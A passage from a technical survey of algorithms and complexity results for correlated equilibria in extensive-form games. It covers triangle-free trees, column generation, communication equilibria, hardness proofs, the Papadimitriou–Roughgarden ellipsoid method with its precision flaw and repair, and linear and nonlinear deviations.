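The condition rules out a chain of three links, from *k* through *h* and *k′* to *h′*. Without such chains, the linked information sets fall into separate groups, each with one central set to which all the others in the group are linked. The mediator can then fill the envelopes as in a tree without chance moves, which has only one such group. In each group, it draws the move at the central set first and then the others, given that move. No play passes through sets in different groups, so the mediator can draw each group's moves separately.

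In each of three versions of a small example tree, chance tosses a coin, player 1 sees the result and goes left or right, and then player 2 moves.

- If player 2 sees neither the coin nor player 1's move, player 2 has one information set, and both of player 1's sets are linked to it. The tree is triangle-free.
- If player 2 sees the coin but not the move, each player has one information set for heads and one for tails. The heads sets are linked to each other, and so are the tails sets. The tree is triangle-free.
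- If player 2 sees the move but not the coin, both of player 1's sets are linked to both of player 2's. The tree is not triangle-free.

A two-player tree is always triangle-free if both players see every chance move, and a program can check whether a tree is triangle-free in polynomial time. Farina and Sandholm proved that, for triangle-free trees, every corner of the polytope defined by the consistency constraints has only 0s and 1s as entries. Linear programs of polynomial size can therefore find the best EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE for these trees.

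The third tree has the same shape as the application game, except that chance picks the student's type, G or B with equal probability. Although this tree isn't triangle-free, the linear program happens to give the right maximum for the sum of the payoffs. The sum is 14 when the professor accepts a G and 6 otherwise, so it can't exceed 10 on average. A mediator can reach 10 by tossing a coin to choose which signal the professor will accept and putting that signal in the envelope for type G. A separate coin toss determines the signal in the envelope for type B. The professor then accepts every G and half of the Bs, and the payoffs are 3.5 for the student and 6.5 for the professor.

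A program of polynomial size can still be very large. Farina and Sandholm tested theirs on Goofspiel, a card game in which two players secretly bid their own cards for prize cards revealed publicly at random. The game has about 3,300 relevant pairs of sequences with three ranks of cards, 270,000 with four, and 36 million with five. For five ranks, the commercial solver Gurobi used about 200 gigabytes of memory and 90 minutes of preprocessing, then took more than 20 minutes per step of its barrier method. An iterative method took about six seconds per step.

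### Exact methods for the hard cases

Zhang and colleagues developed two methods for trees that need not be triangle-free. One works well when the players have little private information, and the other when they have a lot.

The method for little private information treats the mediator as a single decision-maker who chooses every player's moves. It divides the tree into public states, which are groups of nodes such that all players always know whether play is in the group. At each public state, the mediator only needs to know which nodes are still possible given its past recommendations, including nodes that a single player could have reached by disobeying. It then picks a move for every information set that contains such a node. Different past recommendations often leave the same set of possible nodes, and the method merges these cases. The mediator's choices then form a graph, and a randomized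 strategy is a flow through this graph, described by one linear equation per decision point.

The size of the graph depends on the number *k* of private situations that the players together can be in at one public state. If each player has at most *b* moves at a time and the tree has depth *d*, the number of edges is at most a polynomial in the size of the tree times

$$(b+1)^k \ \text{for the NFCCE}, \qquad (b+d-2)^k \ \text{for the EFCCE}, \qquad (bd)^k \ \text{for the EFCE}.$$

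The first bound arises because, for each private situation, a plan either doesn't lead there or picks one of *b* moves. For the other two, the graph must also track where a player may have disobeyed. Suppose two players each hold one of 20 cards and all bets are public. Then *k* is 40, and even with two moves at a time, the factor for the NFCCE is 3⁴⁰, about 10¹⁹. With five cards it is 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

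Zhang and colleagues also proved, under a standard complexity assumption, that for the EFCCE and the EFCE no description of the correlation plans can confine the exponential growth to *k*. This holds even for two players with a constant number of moves at a time. The proof doesn't rule out a method that finds the best equilibrium without describing the correlation plans, but nobody knows of one.

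The method for two-player games with more private information builds the correlation plan from simpler ones, in which one player follows a fixed plan and the other randomizes. If player 1's plan is fixed, the consistency constraints force $z(\sigma,\tau)$ to equal $z(\varnothing,\tau)$ for every σ in the plan and 0 for every other σ. A mediator can always produce these simpler correlation plans, and can produce any other correlation plan as a lottery over them. In the game with the four clauses, fixing player 1's plan means fixing the values of *x* and *y*, which lowers the program's payoff from 1 to 3/4.

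There can be exponentially many tables of this kind, so the method, called two-sided column generation, starts with a few and adds others as needed. It solves a linear program for the best equilibrium among lotteries over the stored tables. The dual solution gives a value for each entry of the correlation plan, which the method uses to search for the table that would improve the result most. It adds this table and repeats until no table brings an improvement. The search takes the most computation because it is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. An earlier version of the method used the stored tables unchanged. The two-sided version also lets the linear program choose a new strategy for either player against the other's strategy in each stored table, so it needs fewer tables.

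The next table gives the time taken to compute the best EFCE using four processor threads and 64 gigabytes of memory, with a limit of six hours. In Battleship, two players place ships on a grid and shoot at each other's ships. In Sheriff, a smuggler tries to bribe a customs officer. In the ride-sharing games, two drivers compete for passengers on a road network. Their game trees are not triangle-free.

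| Game | Leaves | *k* | Consistency constraints only | Mediator's graph | Earlier column generation | Two-sided column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, 2 × 2 grid, 2 rounds | 1,072 | 8 | 0.28 s | 0.17 s | 37 min | 2 min |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 grid, 3 rounds | 191,916 | 12 | out of memory | 1 min 55 s | over 6 h | out of memory |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 grid, 4 rounds | 969,516 | 12 | out of memory | 57 min | out of memory | out of memory |
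| Sheriff, 3 rounds | 5,632 | 12 | 6.5 s | 2.5 s | over 6 h | over 6 h |
| Ride-sharing, small | 400 | 15 | not valid | 0.01 s | 0.54 s | 0.13 s |
| Ride-sharing, large | 4,096 | 44 | not valid | out of memory | over 6 h | 6 min 35 s |

The larger ride-sharing game has 4,096 leaves, but its graph doesn't fit into memory, while the graph for a Battleship game with more than 200 times as many leaves does. Private information affects the size of the graph more than the size of the game tree does. In the same ride-sharing game, the best objective value is 10.961 for the NFCCE, 10.820 for the EFCCE and 10.791 for the EFCE. The value decreases because each notion gives the players more opportunities to deviate than the one before it.

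### A mediator who receives reports

In 2022 Brian Zhang and Sandholm showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of players, with or without chance moves, if the players can send messages to the mediator. At each information set, a player reports what they have learned, and the mediator answers with a recommendation that may depend on all players' reports so far. Game theorists call such an equilibrium a communication equilibrium.

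The mediator now resembles a player with perfect recall, so realization weights μ can describe its strategy. If all players but one are honest and obedient, the remaining player's payoff depends only on μ and on that player's own sequence weights. For player *i*, let $A_i\mu$ contain the payoffs for these sequences, which include false reports and disobedient moves, and let $a_i^\top\mu$ be the payoff from honesty and obedience. The best equilibrium then solves

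$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize } c^\top\mu \quad \text{subject to} \quad & F\mu = f, \quad \mu \ge 0,\\
& E_i^\top v_i \ge A_i\mu, \quad e_i^\top v_i \le a_i^\top\mu \quad \text{for every player } i.
\end{aligned}$$

The inequalities in the last line again come from the dual of the best-response problem. They ensure that no combination of lying and disobeying earns more than honest play. The program has polynomial size because its constraints cover deviations by only one player at a time.

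This is consistent with the hardness result. In the game built from a formula, player 2 can tell the mediator which clause chance has picked, and the mediator can then recommend to player 1 the value that makes player 2's literal true. Both players then get 1 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The mediator in an EFCE can't do this, because it fills player 1's envelopes before chance moves. Zhang and Sandholm describe such a mediator as a player who forgets, and attribute the hardness to this forgetting.

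The method assumes a trusted mediator who stays in private contact with every player during the game and remembers all reports. The result also depends on whether players can lie. In the application game where chance picks the type, type B can report "G", and both types want to be accepted, so both send whichever report gives the best chance. The professor therefore faces even odds between G and B, expects 5 from accepting and 6 from refusing, and always refuses. The payoffs are (0, 6), while an EFCE reaches (3.5, 6.5).

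If students can stay silent but can't lie, the mediator can tell the professor to accept exactly the Gs, which gives payoffs of (2, 8). In any EFCE where every G gets in, the professor gets less, because at least one signal must always get a student accepted, so a B who guesses gets in at least half the time. Zhang and Sandholm's program also covers reports that players can partly falsify, provided that whenever a player in situation 1 can pass for one in situation 2, and a player in situation 2 can pass for one in situation 3, a player in situation 1 can also pass for one in situation 3.

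### How hard each notion is

Cheval and colleagues showed that when the mediator only sends recommendations, deciding whether some equilibrium reaches a given total payoff is NP-complete in games with any number of players and chance moves. This holds for the EFCE, EFCCE, NFCCE, AFCE and the coarse form of the AFCE.

The new part was membership in NP, which requires a short proof that a good equilibrium exists. A mediator's distribution could involve exponentially many combinations of plans, but only certain probabilities matter for an EFCE. For each leaf, these are the probability that all the recommendations lead there and, for each recommendation that a player could disobey on the way, the probability that the mediator makes this recommendation while the other players' recommendations lead to the leaf. If there are *R* such probabilities, any distribution can be replaced by one over at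 most *R* + 1 combinations of plans that gives them the same values. Koller and Megiddo used the same argument to shorten mixed strategies. A short proof lists these combinations, and a linear program finds their probabilities, so the difficulty lies in finding the right list.

For the AFCE, the problem is NP-complete even with two players and no chance moves. Cheval and colleagues again build a game from a formula. Player 2 can end the game at once, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of −1, or pick a clause and then a literal in it. Player 1 sees only the literal's variable and declares it true or false. The payoffs are again 2 and −1 if the literal is true, but both players get 0 if it is false. If the formula is satisfiable, the mediator can recommend that player 2 end the game, and prepare a true literal to recommend for each clause. The agent at the root gains nothing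 by picking a clause, because the next agent obeys and picks the true literal. The payoffs then add up to 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the literal recommended for some clause must be false with positive probability, so the agent at the root would rather pick that clause than lose 1 for sure. No AFCE then has a payoff sum of 1.

Finding the best NFCE is harder still. Cheval and colleagues proved that, with many players and chance moves, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. Their game uses fair bets to force the mediator to randomize over exponentially many combinations of plans. One player declares the truth values of variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and each variable also has its own player. Chance picks one of three kinds of test.

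- Player *i* has to repeat the value of an earlier variable. To pass this test every time, player *i*'s plan must contain the values of $x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}$.
- Player *i* can bet on the value of $x_i$ at even odds or decline. The objective requires that player *i* always decline.
- Another player has to name a part of the formula that proves it true, without knowing which variable chance is testing.

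Players read their whole plans before the game starts, so player *i* knows the earlier values when deciding whether to bet. Player *i* declines only if $x_i$ is equally likely to be true or false given those values. All $2^n$ assignments therefore have the same probability, and the mediator passes every test only if all of them satisfy the formula. If the bets for some variables are left out, the mediator can choose their values based on the earlier ones. The game then encodes statements such as "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that for every $x_3$ the formula is true", and deciding whether these are true is a standard PSPACE-hard problem. The short proofs that work for the EFCE don't work here, because the best NFCE may need exponentially many combinations of plans.

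In payoff tables, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium, but in game trees the best NFCE is harder to find. Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium reaches a given total payoff takes only polynomial memory, so deciding this for an NFCE is at least as hard, and harder unless two complexity classes that most researchers consider different are equal.

In 2026 Florian Horn, one of Cheval's co-authors, raised the lower bound further by proving that the problem for the NFCE with chance moves is EXPTIME-complete, according to Cheval and colleagues. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. The obvious method, writing out the payoff table and solving its linear program, takes exponential time, so the upper and lower bounds now match. Unlike the NP-hardness results, Horn's result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P =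 NP, because some problems solvable in exponential time provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

| Equilibrium with the best payoff | Two players, no chance moves | Two players, triangle-free | Two players, any chance moves | Many players, any chance moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCCE, EFCCE, EFCE | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| AFCE and its coarse form | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
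| NFCE | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | EXPTIME-complete |
| Communication equilibrium | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

The exact complexity of finding the best NFCE is unknown for two-player games and for games with many players and no chance moves. Cheval and colleagues first posted their results in July 2025. An earlier version also claimed PSPACE-hardness for games without chance moves, using a generalization of von Stengel and Forges's gadget. They found that the generalized gadget doesn't support this claim and withdrew it in the July 2026 version.

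## Finding any extensive-form correlated equilibrium with the ellipsoid method, 2005–2026

Finding the best EFCE is NP-hard for trees with chance moves or more than two players, but some EFCE, with no control over which one, can be found in polynomial time for every tree with perfect recall. The algorithm comes from work on large games in which many players each move once, at the same time.

Suppose thirty players sit on a network, each chooses between two actions, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of three neighbours. The game can be described with 16 payoffs per player, or 480 numbers. The full payoff table has 2³⁰ cells, more than a billion, and the linear program for correlated equilibria has one unknown for each cell but only 60 incentive constraints. Papadimitriou's *Computing correlated equilibria in multi-player games* (2005) gives an algorithm for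 finding a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the shorter description. The 2008 journal version, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, applies it to network games, congestion games (in which players choose routes that slow down as more players use them), and several other classes.

The algorithm requires that the number of players and the number of actions each player has be polynomial in the length of the game's description, and that expected payoffs can be computed quickly when the players randomize independently. In the network game, an expected payoff is a sum of sixteen terms.

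### A program with no solution

Let $p_s$ be the probability that the mediator draws cell *s*. The matrix *U* has one row for each incentive constraint, and its entry for cell *s* is what the player concerned would lose there by switching from one action to another. The program is

$$\text{maximize } \sum_s p_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad Up \ge 0, \quad p \ge 0.$$

It leaves out the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. If any *p* other than zero satisfies the constraints, so does every multiple of it, and the maximum is infinite. Dividing such a *p* by its total gives a correlated equilibrium. The dual program asks for a vector *y* with

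$$U^\top y \le -1, \qquad y \ge 0,$$

and duality implies that it has no solution exactly when a correlated equilibrium exists. In the network game, this dual has 60 unknowns and a billion inequalities.

We can read a player's entry $y_{ij}$ as the rate at which the player switches from action *i* to action *j*. The inequality for cell *s* then requires the players' gains from switching at these rates, starting from *s*, to add up to at least 1, counting each player's gain with the other players' actions fixed. A feasible dual solution must satisfy this inequality for every cell with the same rates.

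No rates can achieve that. Given any *y*, let each player randomize independently, with probabilities *q* that satisfy

$$q_i \sum_j y_{ij} = \sum_j q_j\, y_{ji} \quad \text{for every action } i.$$

The left side is the probability that flows out of action *i* through switching, and the right side is what flows in. Such a *q* always exists because it is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a random process that jumps from *i* to *j* at the rate $y_{ij}$. Switching leaves the player's probabilities unchanged, so it also leaves their expected payoff unchanged, whatever the others do. The average gain over all cells is therefore 0, so the gain can't be at least 1 in every cell. Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler used duality in 1989 to prove that correlated equilibria exist without relying on Nash's theorem, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden turned a version of their argument into an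 algorithm.

They run the ellipsoid method on the dual although they know it has no solution, and call this the "ellipsoid against hope". At each centre *y*, the separation oracle computes the stationary distributions and returns the average of the dual's inequalities, weighted by the probabilities of the cells. The averaged inequality requires a gain of at least 1, but the gain at *y* is 0, so the inequality cuts off *y*. After polynomially many rounds the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution, and the method stops with a list of *L* cuts.

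The algorithm runs the ellipsoid method to obtain its cuts. If these *L* inequalities have no common solution, then by duality there are weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_L$ for which the mixture of the *L* product distributions satisfies every incentive constraint. A second, small linear program finds the weights. Its coefficients are differences between expected payoffs under independent randomization, so the algorithm needs a fast way to compute them. The mediator then draws one of the *L* distributions according to the weights and draws each player's action from it independently.

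### Tickets and inspectors

One can follow the oracle by hand in a game with two actions per player. For example, a passenger buys a ticket or dodges the fare, and an inspector checks the carriage or skips it.

| | Check | Skip |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Dodge | −3, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let *a* be the passenger's rate of switching from buying to dodging and *b* the rate back. Let *c* be the inspector's rate from checking to skipping and *d* the rate back. The dual's four inequalities are

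$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{buy, check:} & c - 3a &\ge 1, & \qquad &\text{buy, skip:} & a - d &\ge 1,\\
&\text{dodge, check:} & 3b - c &\ge 1, & &\text{dodge, skip:} & d - b &\ge 1.
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the inequalities with weights 1, 3, 1 and 3 gives 0 ≥ 8, so they have no solution. Dividing the weights by 8 gives the game's only correlated equilibrium, in which the passenger buys half the time and the inspector independently checks a quarter of the time.

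With two actions each, the stationary distributions have the passenger buying with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*) and the inspector checking with probability *d*/(*c* + *d*). If all four rates are 1, both probabilities are 1/2 and each cell has weight 1/4. The average of the four inequalities is then (*b* − *a*)/2 ≥ 1, and the oracle returns the cut *b* ≥ *a* + 2. If the next point has *b* = 3 and the other rates are still 1, the passenger buys with probability 3/4, and the cut is *b* + *c* − 3*a* − *d* ≥ 4.

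### The precision flaw

The algorithm relies on the cuts contradicting each other once the ellipsoid is small enough, but they may not. The ellipsoid method starts from a ball that must contain a solution if there is one, and the radius it needs depends on the number of digits in the inequalities. The averaged cuts have more digits than the inequalities they come from, so they may have a common solution outside the ball.

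This can happen in the ticket game. At every point that satisfies the cut *b* ≥ *a* + 2, the oracle makes the passenger buy with probability above 1/2. In the equilibrium this probability is exactly 1/2, so these later distributions cannot contribute to it. The starting distribution alone has too much checking. As long as the later points satisfy the starting cut, adding more cuts never leads to a contradiction. The algorithm's mixture may come close to the equilibrium but never reaches it.

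Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had noticed the extra digits and tried to control them by rounding the probabilities. In October 2010, *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar) showed that rounding isn't enough to compute an exact equilibrium. Its counterexample is a symmetric game with three players and two actions each. The game has only one correlated equilibrium that mixes product distributions in which all players randomize alike, and that equilibrium has irrational probabilities. The oracle treats identical players alike if their rates are the same, so the algorithm can only approach this equilibrium. A small modification was enough to compute approximate equilibria in time polynomial in the number of correct digits.

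Stein and colleagues withdrew their preprint within two weeks, but Papadimitriou and Roughgarden acknowledged the flaw the same year. The flaw did not show that exact equilibria are hard to find, since the constraints are linear and a game with rational payoffs always has a rational correlated equilibrium.

### Cuts from single cells

Jiang and Leyton-Brown's *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* repaired the algorithm by changing only the oracle. If the average gain over the cells is 0, at least one cell has a gain of 0 or less, and that cell's inequality cuts off the point. The inequality's coefficients have the same digits as those in the original program, so the precision problem disappears.

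The oracle fixes one player's action at a time, because checking a billion cells one by one would take too long. For each action of player 1, it computes the average gain if player 1 plays that action and the others still randomize. At least one action has an average of 0 or less, so the oracle fixes one such action and moves on to player 2, continuing until every player has a fixed action. For the thirty players on the network, this takes at most 60 averages.

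With points picked by hand instead of by the ellipsoid method, a run on the ticket game looks like this:

| Point (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | Probability of buying | Probability of checking | Cell | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | buy, check | *c* ≥ 3*a* + 1 |
| 1, 1, 4, 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 | dodge, check | 3*b* ≥ *c* + 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 1 | 2/3 | 1/5 | dodge, skip | *d* ≥ *b* + 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2/3 | 3/7 | buy, skip | *a* ≥ *d* + 1 |

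At the point (1, 1, 4, 1), for example, the average gain is +0.2 if the passenger buys and −0.2 if the passenger dodges, so the oracle fixes "dodge". If the inspector then checks, the gain is 3 − 4 = −1, so "dodge, check" is a violated cell. After four cuts the inequalities have no common solution, and the small linear program gives the exact equilibrium, with probabilities 1/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 3/8 for the four cells in the order of the table.

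The repaired algorithm also finds a simpler equilibrium. If each player *p* has $m_p$ actions, the equilibrium puts positive probability on at most $1 + \sum_p m_p(m_p - 1)$ cells, which is 61 of the billion cells in the network game. The algorithm also works on symmetric games, because the oracle chooses the players' actions one player at a time and can give identical players different actions.

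### From tables to trees

Players in a game tree have exponentially many plans, so a dual with a switching rate for every pair of plans would be too large. In *Computing an Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium in Polynomial Time*, Huang and von Stengel (2008) avoided this by using the EFCE, in which a player who disobeys a recommendation has not yet seen the recommendations for later moves. The sequence form can therefore describe everything the player might do next.

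Let $z_s$ be the probability that the mediator draws *s*, which now stands for a complete plan for every player. The payoff from obeying a recommendation is linear in *z*, and so is the payoff from any sequence a player could follow after disobeying. With an auxiliary vector *v* for the best payoffs after disobeying, the incentive constraints form a system with polynomially many rows, and the program and its dual are

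$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{maximize } \sum_s z_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az + Bv \ge 0, \quad z \ge 0,\\
&\text{find } y \ge 0 \quad \text{with} \quad A^\top y \le -1, \quad B^\top y = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Chance moves cause no difficulty here, unlike in the program with correlation plans, because *z* is defined as a distribution over complete plans. This definition also gives the program an exponential number of unknowns.

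For each recommendation σ to a player, *y* contains a rate $y^\sigma$ at which the player abandons σ and a weight $y^\sigma_\tau$ for each sequence τ that the player might follow instead. The equation $B^\top y = 0$ requires the weights of the moves at the information set where the player disobeys to add up to $y^\sigma$, and the weights of the moves at each later information set to add up to the weight of the sequence leading there. These are the constraints on a realization plan, scaled by $y^\sigma$.

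The oracle needs a strategy that such switching leaves unchanged. For the player's sequence weights *x*, this means

$$x_\tau \sum_{\sigma \sqsubseteq \tau} y^\sigma \;=\; \sum_{\sigma} x_\sigma\, y^\sigma_\tau \quad \text{for every nonempty sequence } \tau,$$

where the sum on the left runs over the recommendations that τ begins with, including τ itself. The left side is the weight that τ loses when the player abandons one of these recommendations, and the right side is what τ gains from others. One can solve the equations from the root downwards. At each information set, the weights from earlier sets are already known, and what remains is a small Markov chain on the moves there.

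For example, in the application game, suppose the student abandons the recommendation G at rate 1 to play B and X, abandons B at rate 2 to play G and Y, and, when told to send Y as a G, sends X instead at rate 1.

- At the root, $1 \cdot x_G = 2 \cdot x_B$, so $x_G = 2/3$ and $x_B = 1/3$.
- After G, the sequence GY loses weight at the combined rate 2 and gains $2x_B = 2/3$. Hence $x_{GY} = 1/3$, which leaves $x_{GX} = 1/3$.
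- After B, the sequence BX loses weight at rate 2 and gains $x_G = 2/3$, so $x_{BX} = 1/3$ and $x_{BY} = 0$.

The student therefore picks G with probability 2/3 and then either signal with equal probability, and always sends X as a B. If the professor accepts X with probability $a_X$ and Y with probability $a_Y$, the three kinds of disobedience bring the student

$$\frac{8a_X - 4a_Y}{3}, \qquad \frac{8a_Y - 12a_X}{3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4a_X - 4a_Y}{3},$$

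which add up to zero for every $a_X$ and $a_Y$.

Doing the same for every player gives a behaviour strategy for each, with a total gain of zero, so the oracle always finds a cut. Because the players randomize independently, the oracle can compute the coefficients of the cut from the tree without listing plans. The rest of the algorithm is the same as for simultaneous moves. Huang and von Stengel's cuts were also averages, so they had the same precision flaw. Jiang and Leyton-Brown removed it by choosing a single move at each information set in turn. The algorithm then finds an exact EFCE, a lottery over polynomially many combinations of plans, in time polynomial in the size of the tree, for any number of players and any chance moves.

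### Why the method can't choose

The algorithm doesn't contradict the hardness of finding the best EFCE, because its oracle no longer works once the program has an objective. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden explain this for payoff tables. If the program maximizes the sum of the payoffs $w_s$, the dual has an extra unknown *t*, and the inequality for cell *s* requires a total gain of at least $w_s - t$. Because that number can be negative, an average gain of zero no longer guarantees a violated inequality. Even at *y* = 0, the oracle would have to decide whether some cell has a payoff sum above *t*. In the trees built from logical formulas, this means deciding whether the formula has a solution.

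Users therefore have to accept whatever equilibrium the method returns. In the application game, the professor's refusal of everyone is an EFCE with payoffs (0, 6), and the method does not favour the coin scheme, with payoffs (4, 10), over it. Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest that the oracle could choose cells with high payoffs when several are violated, but this is only a heuristic.

### How large a polynomial can be

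For simultaneous-move games, Jiang and Leyton-Brown bound the number of ellipsoid steps by

$$5N\,(5N^4 + 7N^5)\ln u,$$

where *u* is the largest payoff and *N* is the sum of the squares of the players' numbers of actions. The bound is of order $N^6 \ln u$. For players with two actions each and payoffs up to 100, it works out as follows.

| Players | *N* | Cells in the table | Bound on the number of steps | Time at a million steps per second |
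|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 1,024 | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 8 days |
| 30 | 120 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 15 years |
| 54 | 216 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 520 years |
| 100 | 400 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 21,000 years |

With ten players, an ordinary solver could solve the full linear program, which has 1,024 unknowns, almost immediately. The bound falls below the number of cells only from 54 players on, and by then neither approach is feasible. The assumed speed of a million steps per second is also generous, because each step updates an *N* × *N* matrix and calls the oracle.

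These are upper limits, not running times. Jiang and Leyton-Brown only wanted to prove that the time is polynomial, and they note that their estimates can be tightened. For example, *N* counts pairs that compare an action with itself. When there are two actions, dropping those pairs halves *N* and divides the bound by about 64. They also expect the cuts from single cells to be deeper than the averaged ones, so the method should need fewer steps, though each step takes more work.

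### Linear deviations

Farina and Pipis (2024), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, extended the ellipsoid approach to more deviations than an EFCE has to deter. They describe a deviation as a function φ that maps a player's recommended plan to another strategy, and write Φ for the set of functions that the equilibrium must deter. A larger Φ gives a stronger equilibrium.

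A linear deviation multiplies the vector of sequence weights by a fixed matrix *M* that maps every realization plan to a realization plan. The deviations that an EFCE deters are only some of the linear ones. In the application game, for example, one matrix moves the weight of GX to BX and the weight of GY to BY, and leaves the plans for type B unchanged. A student who uses it always picks B but sends the signal recommended for type G. Under the coin scheme, the professor accepts this student every time, and the student gets 6 instead of 4. This deviation is impossible in an EFCE because the recommendations are in sealed envelopes.

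A linear-deviation correlated equilibrium (LCE) must deter all linear deviations. With this matrix, the student would gain 2 whenever the professor accepts a G, so the professor never accepts a G in any LCE of the application game. By the same argument as for an NFCE, the payoffs are (0, 6). Every NFCE is an LCE, and every LCE is an EFCE.

To compute an LCE, Farina and Pipis set up a zero-sum game between a mediator, who chooses a combination of plans, and a deviator, who chooses a deviation for every player. The mediator's payoff is what the players lose in total by deviating. An equilibrium exists if the mediator can guarantee at least 0. They prove that computing a best response for the mediator is NP-hard, but show that the ellipsoid method needs only a "good-enough" response, which is any reply that gives the mediator at least 0.

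A fixed point of each player's deviation provides such a response, because a strategy that the deviation leaves unchanged can't gain from it. For a linear deviation, one finds it by solving

$$x = Mx, \qquad Ex = e, \qquad x \ge 0,$$

where $Ex = e$ are the rules for realization plans. This small linear program always has a solution, because a continuous function from a polytope to itself has a fixed point. It replaces the computation from the root downwards that Huang and von Stengel needed.

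To get cuts from single plans, the oracle writes each fixed point as a lottery over plans and tries only the plans in that lottery. The lottery needs at most one more plan than the player has sequences. Koller and Megiddo's bound on mixed strategies uses the same property of polytopes.

The method also needs a short description of the allowed matrices. Farina and Pipis had found one in 2023, with polynomially many linear constraints. Exact LCEs can therefore be computed in polynomial time in any tree with perfect recall, but the polynomial is even larger than the one for payoff tables. Their bound on the number of oracle calls is of order $N^7\varphi$, where φ here measures the digits in the constraints and *N* is the sum of the squares of the players' numbers of sequences. For two players who each see one of 20 cards and then bet or fold, *N* is 3,362 and $N^7$ is about 5 × 10²⁴.

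### Beyond linear deviations

When a strategy set is not a polytope with a short list of constraints, it may be hard to tell whether a matrix keeps every strategy inside the set. Constantinos Daskalakis, Gabriele Farina and colleagues solved this problem for general convex sets in 2025. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues describe the idea in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026). Given a matrix, the oracle finds either a strategy that serves as a good-enough response or one that the matrix sends outside the set. A strategy sent outside the set gives a cut that rules out the matrix, so the algorithm never has to describe all allowed matrices in advance.

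Brian Zhang, Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues went on to nonlinear deviations the same year. Their deviations have the form

$$\phi(x) = K\,m(x),$$

where the vector $m(x)$ lists certain fixed functions of the strategy, called features, and the matrix *K* can vary. The number of features must be polynomial. For a player who sees one of 20 cards and bets or folds, a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. Linear deviations need 21 features, one for each choice and a constant. Products of two choices bring the number to 211, and products of three to 1,351. If all products are allowed, there are 1,048,576 features, and every function of the plan becomes a possible deviation. That is the NFCE, where this approach no longer runs in polynomial time.

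Fixed points of nonlinear functions can be hard to compute, but the oracle doesn't need them. A lottery over strategies is enough if the deviation leaves its average unchanged, so that

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)] = \mathbb{E}[x].$$

In a tree, the expected payoff is linear in a player's own sequence weights, so it depends only on this average. One can approximate such a lottery by starting from any strategy $x_0$, applying φ *M* times, and picking one of $x_0, \dots, x_{M-1}$ uniformly at random. Applying φ to the chosen strategy then changes the average by only $(x_M - x_0)/M$. An error of a thousandth therefore takes about a thousand applications of φ, and an error of a billionth takes about a billion.

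A second ellipsoid run inside the first does better, because its running time grows only with the number of digits. It looks for a direction *v* in which φ moves every strategy forward. No such direction exists, because φ cannot move the strategy farthest along *v* any farther without leaving the set. Like the first run, this one therefore works on a system with no solution, and its cuts combine into the lottery.

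### Payoffs that curve

A lottery's average strategy no longer determines its expected payoff when payoffs are concave in a player's own strategy instead of linear. Suppose the strategies are the numbers from −1 to 1, the payoff is $-x^2$, and the deviation replaces every number with 0. A lottery with even odds on −1 and 1 has average 0 both before and after the deviation, but the player gets −1 by obeying and 0 by deviating.

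For such games, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that deterring even one nonlinear deviation per player can be as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction, a function that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. No polynomial-time algorithm for this problem is known when distance is measured in an arbitrary way and the number of correct digits is part of the input. In their game, both players choose points, with payoffs

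$$u_1 = -\|x - y\|, \qquad u_2 = -\|y - f(x)\|,$$

and the only deviation for either player is to apply the contraction *f* to the recommended point. If both players' gains are at most ε, adding them gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - y\| - \|f(x) - f(y)\|\big] \le 2\varepsilon.$$

Since *f* shrinks distances, *x* and *y* must be close together on average. Player 2's constraint then implies that *y* is close to *f*(*y*), so the equilibrium gives an approximate fixed point of *f*.

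The difficulty depends on both the payoffs and the deviations. If the deviations are linear, the algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues still works for concave payoffs, because it finds a single strategy that the deviation doesn't change. If the payoffs are quadratic and the number of players is fixed, Anagnostides and colleagues can handle any deviation set with polynomially many features, using three nested ellipsoid runs. For general concave payoffs and a fixed number of players, applying φ repeatedly still gives an algorithm, but its running time is polynomial in 1/ε instead of in the number of digits of precision. Game trees avoid this difficulty because their payoffs are linear in each player's own sequence weights.

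## Correlated equilibrium of whole strategies, 2008–2026

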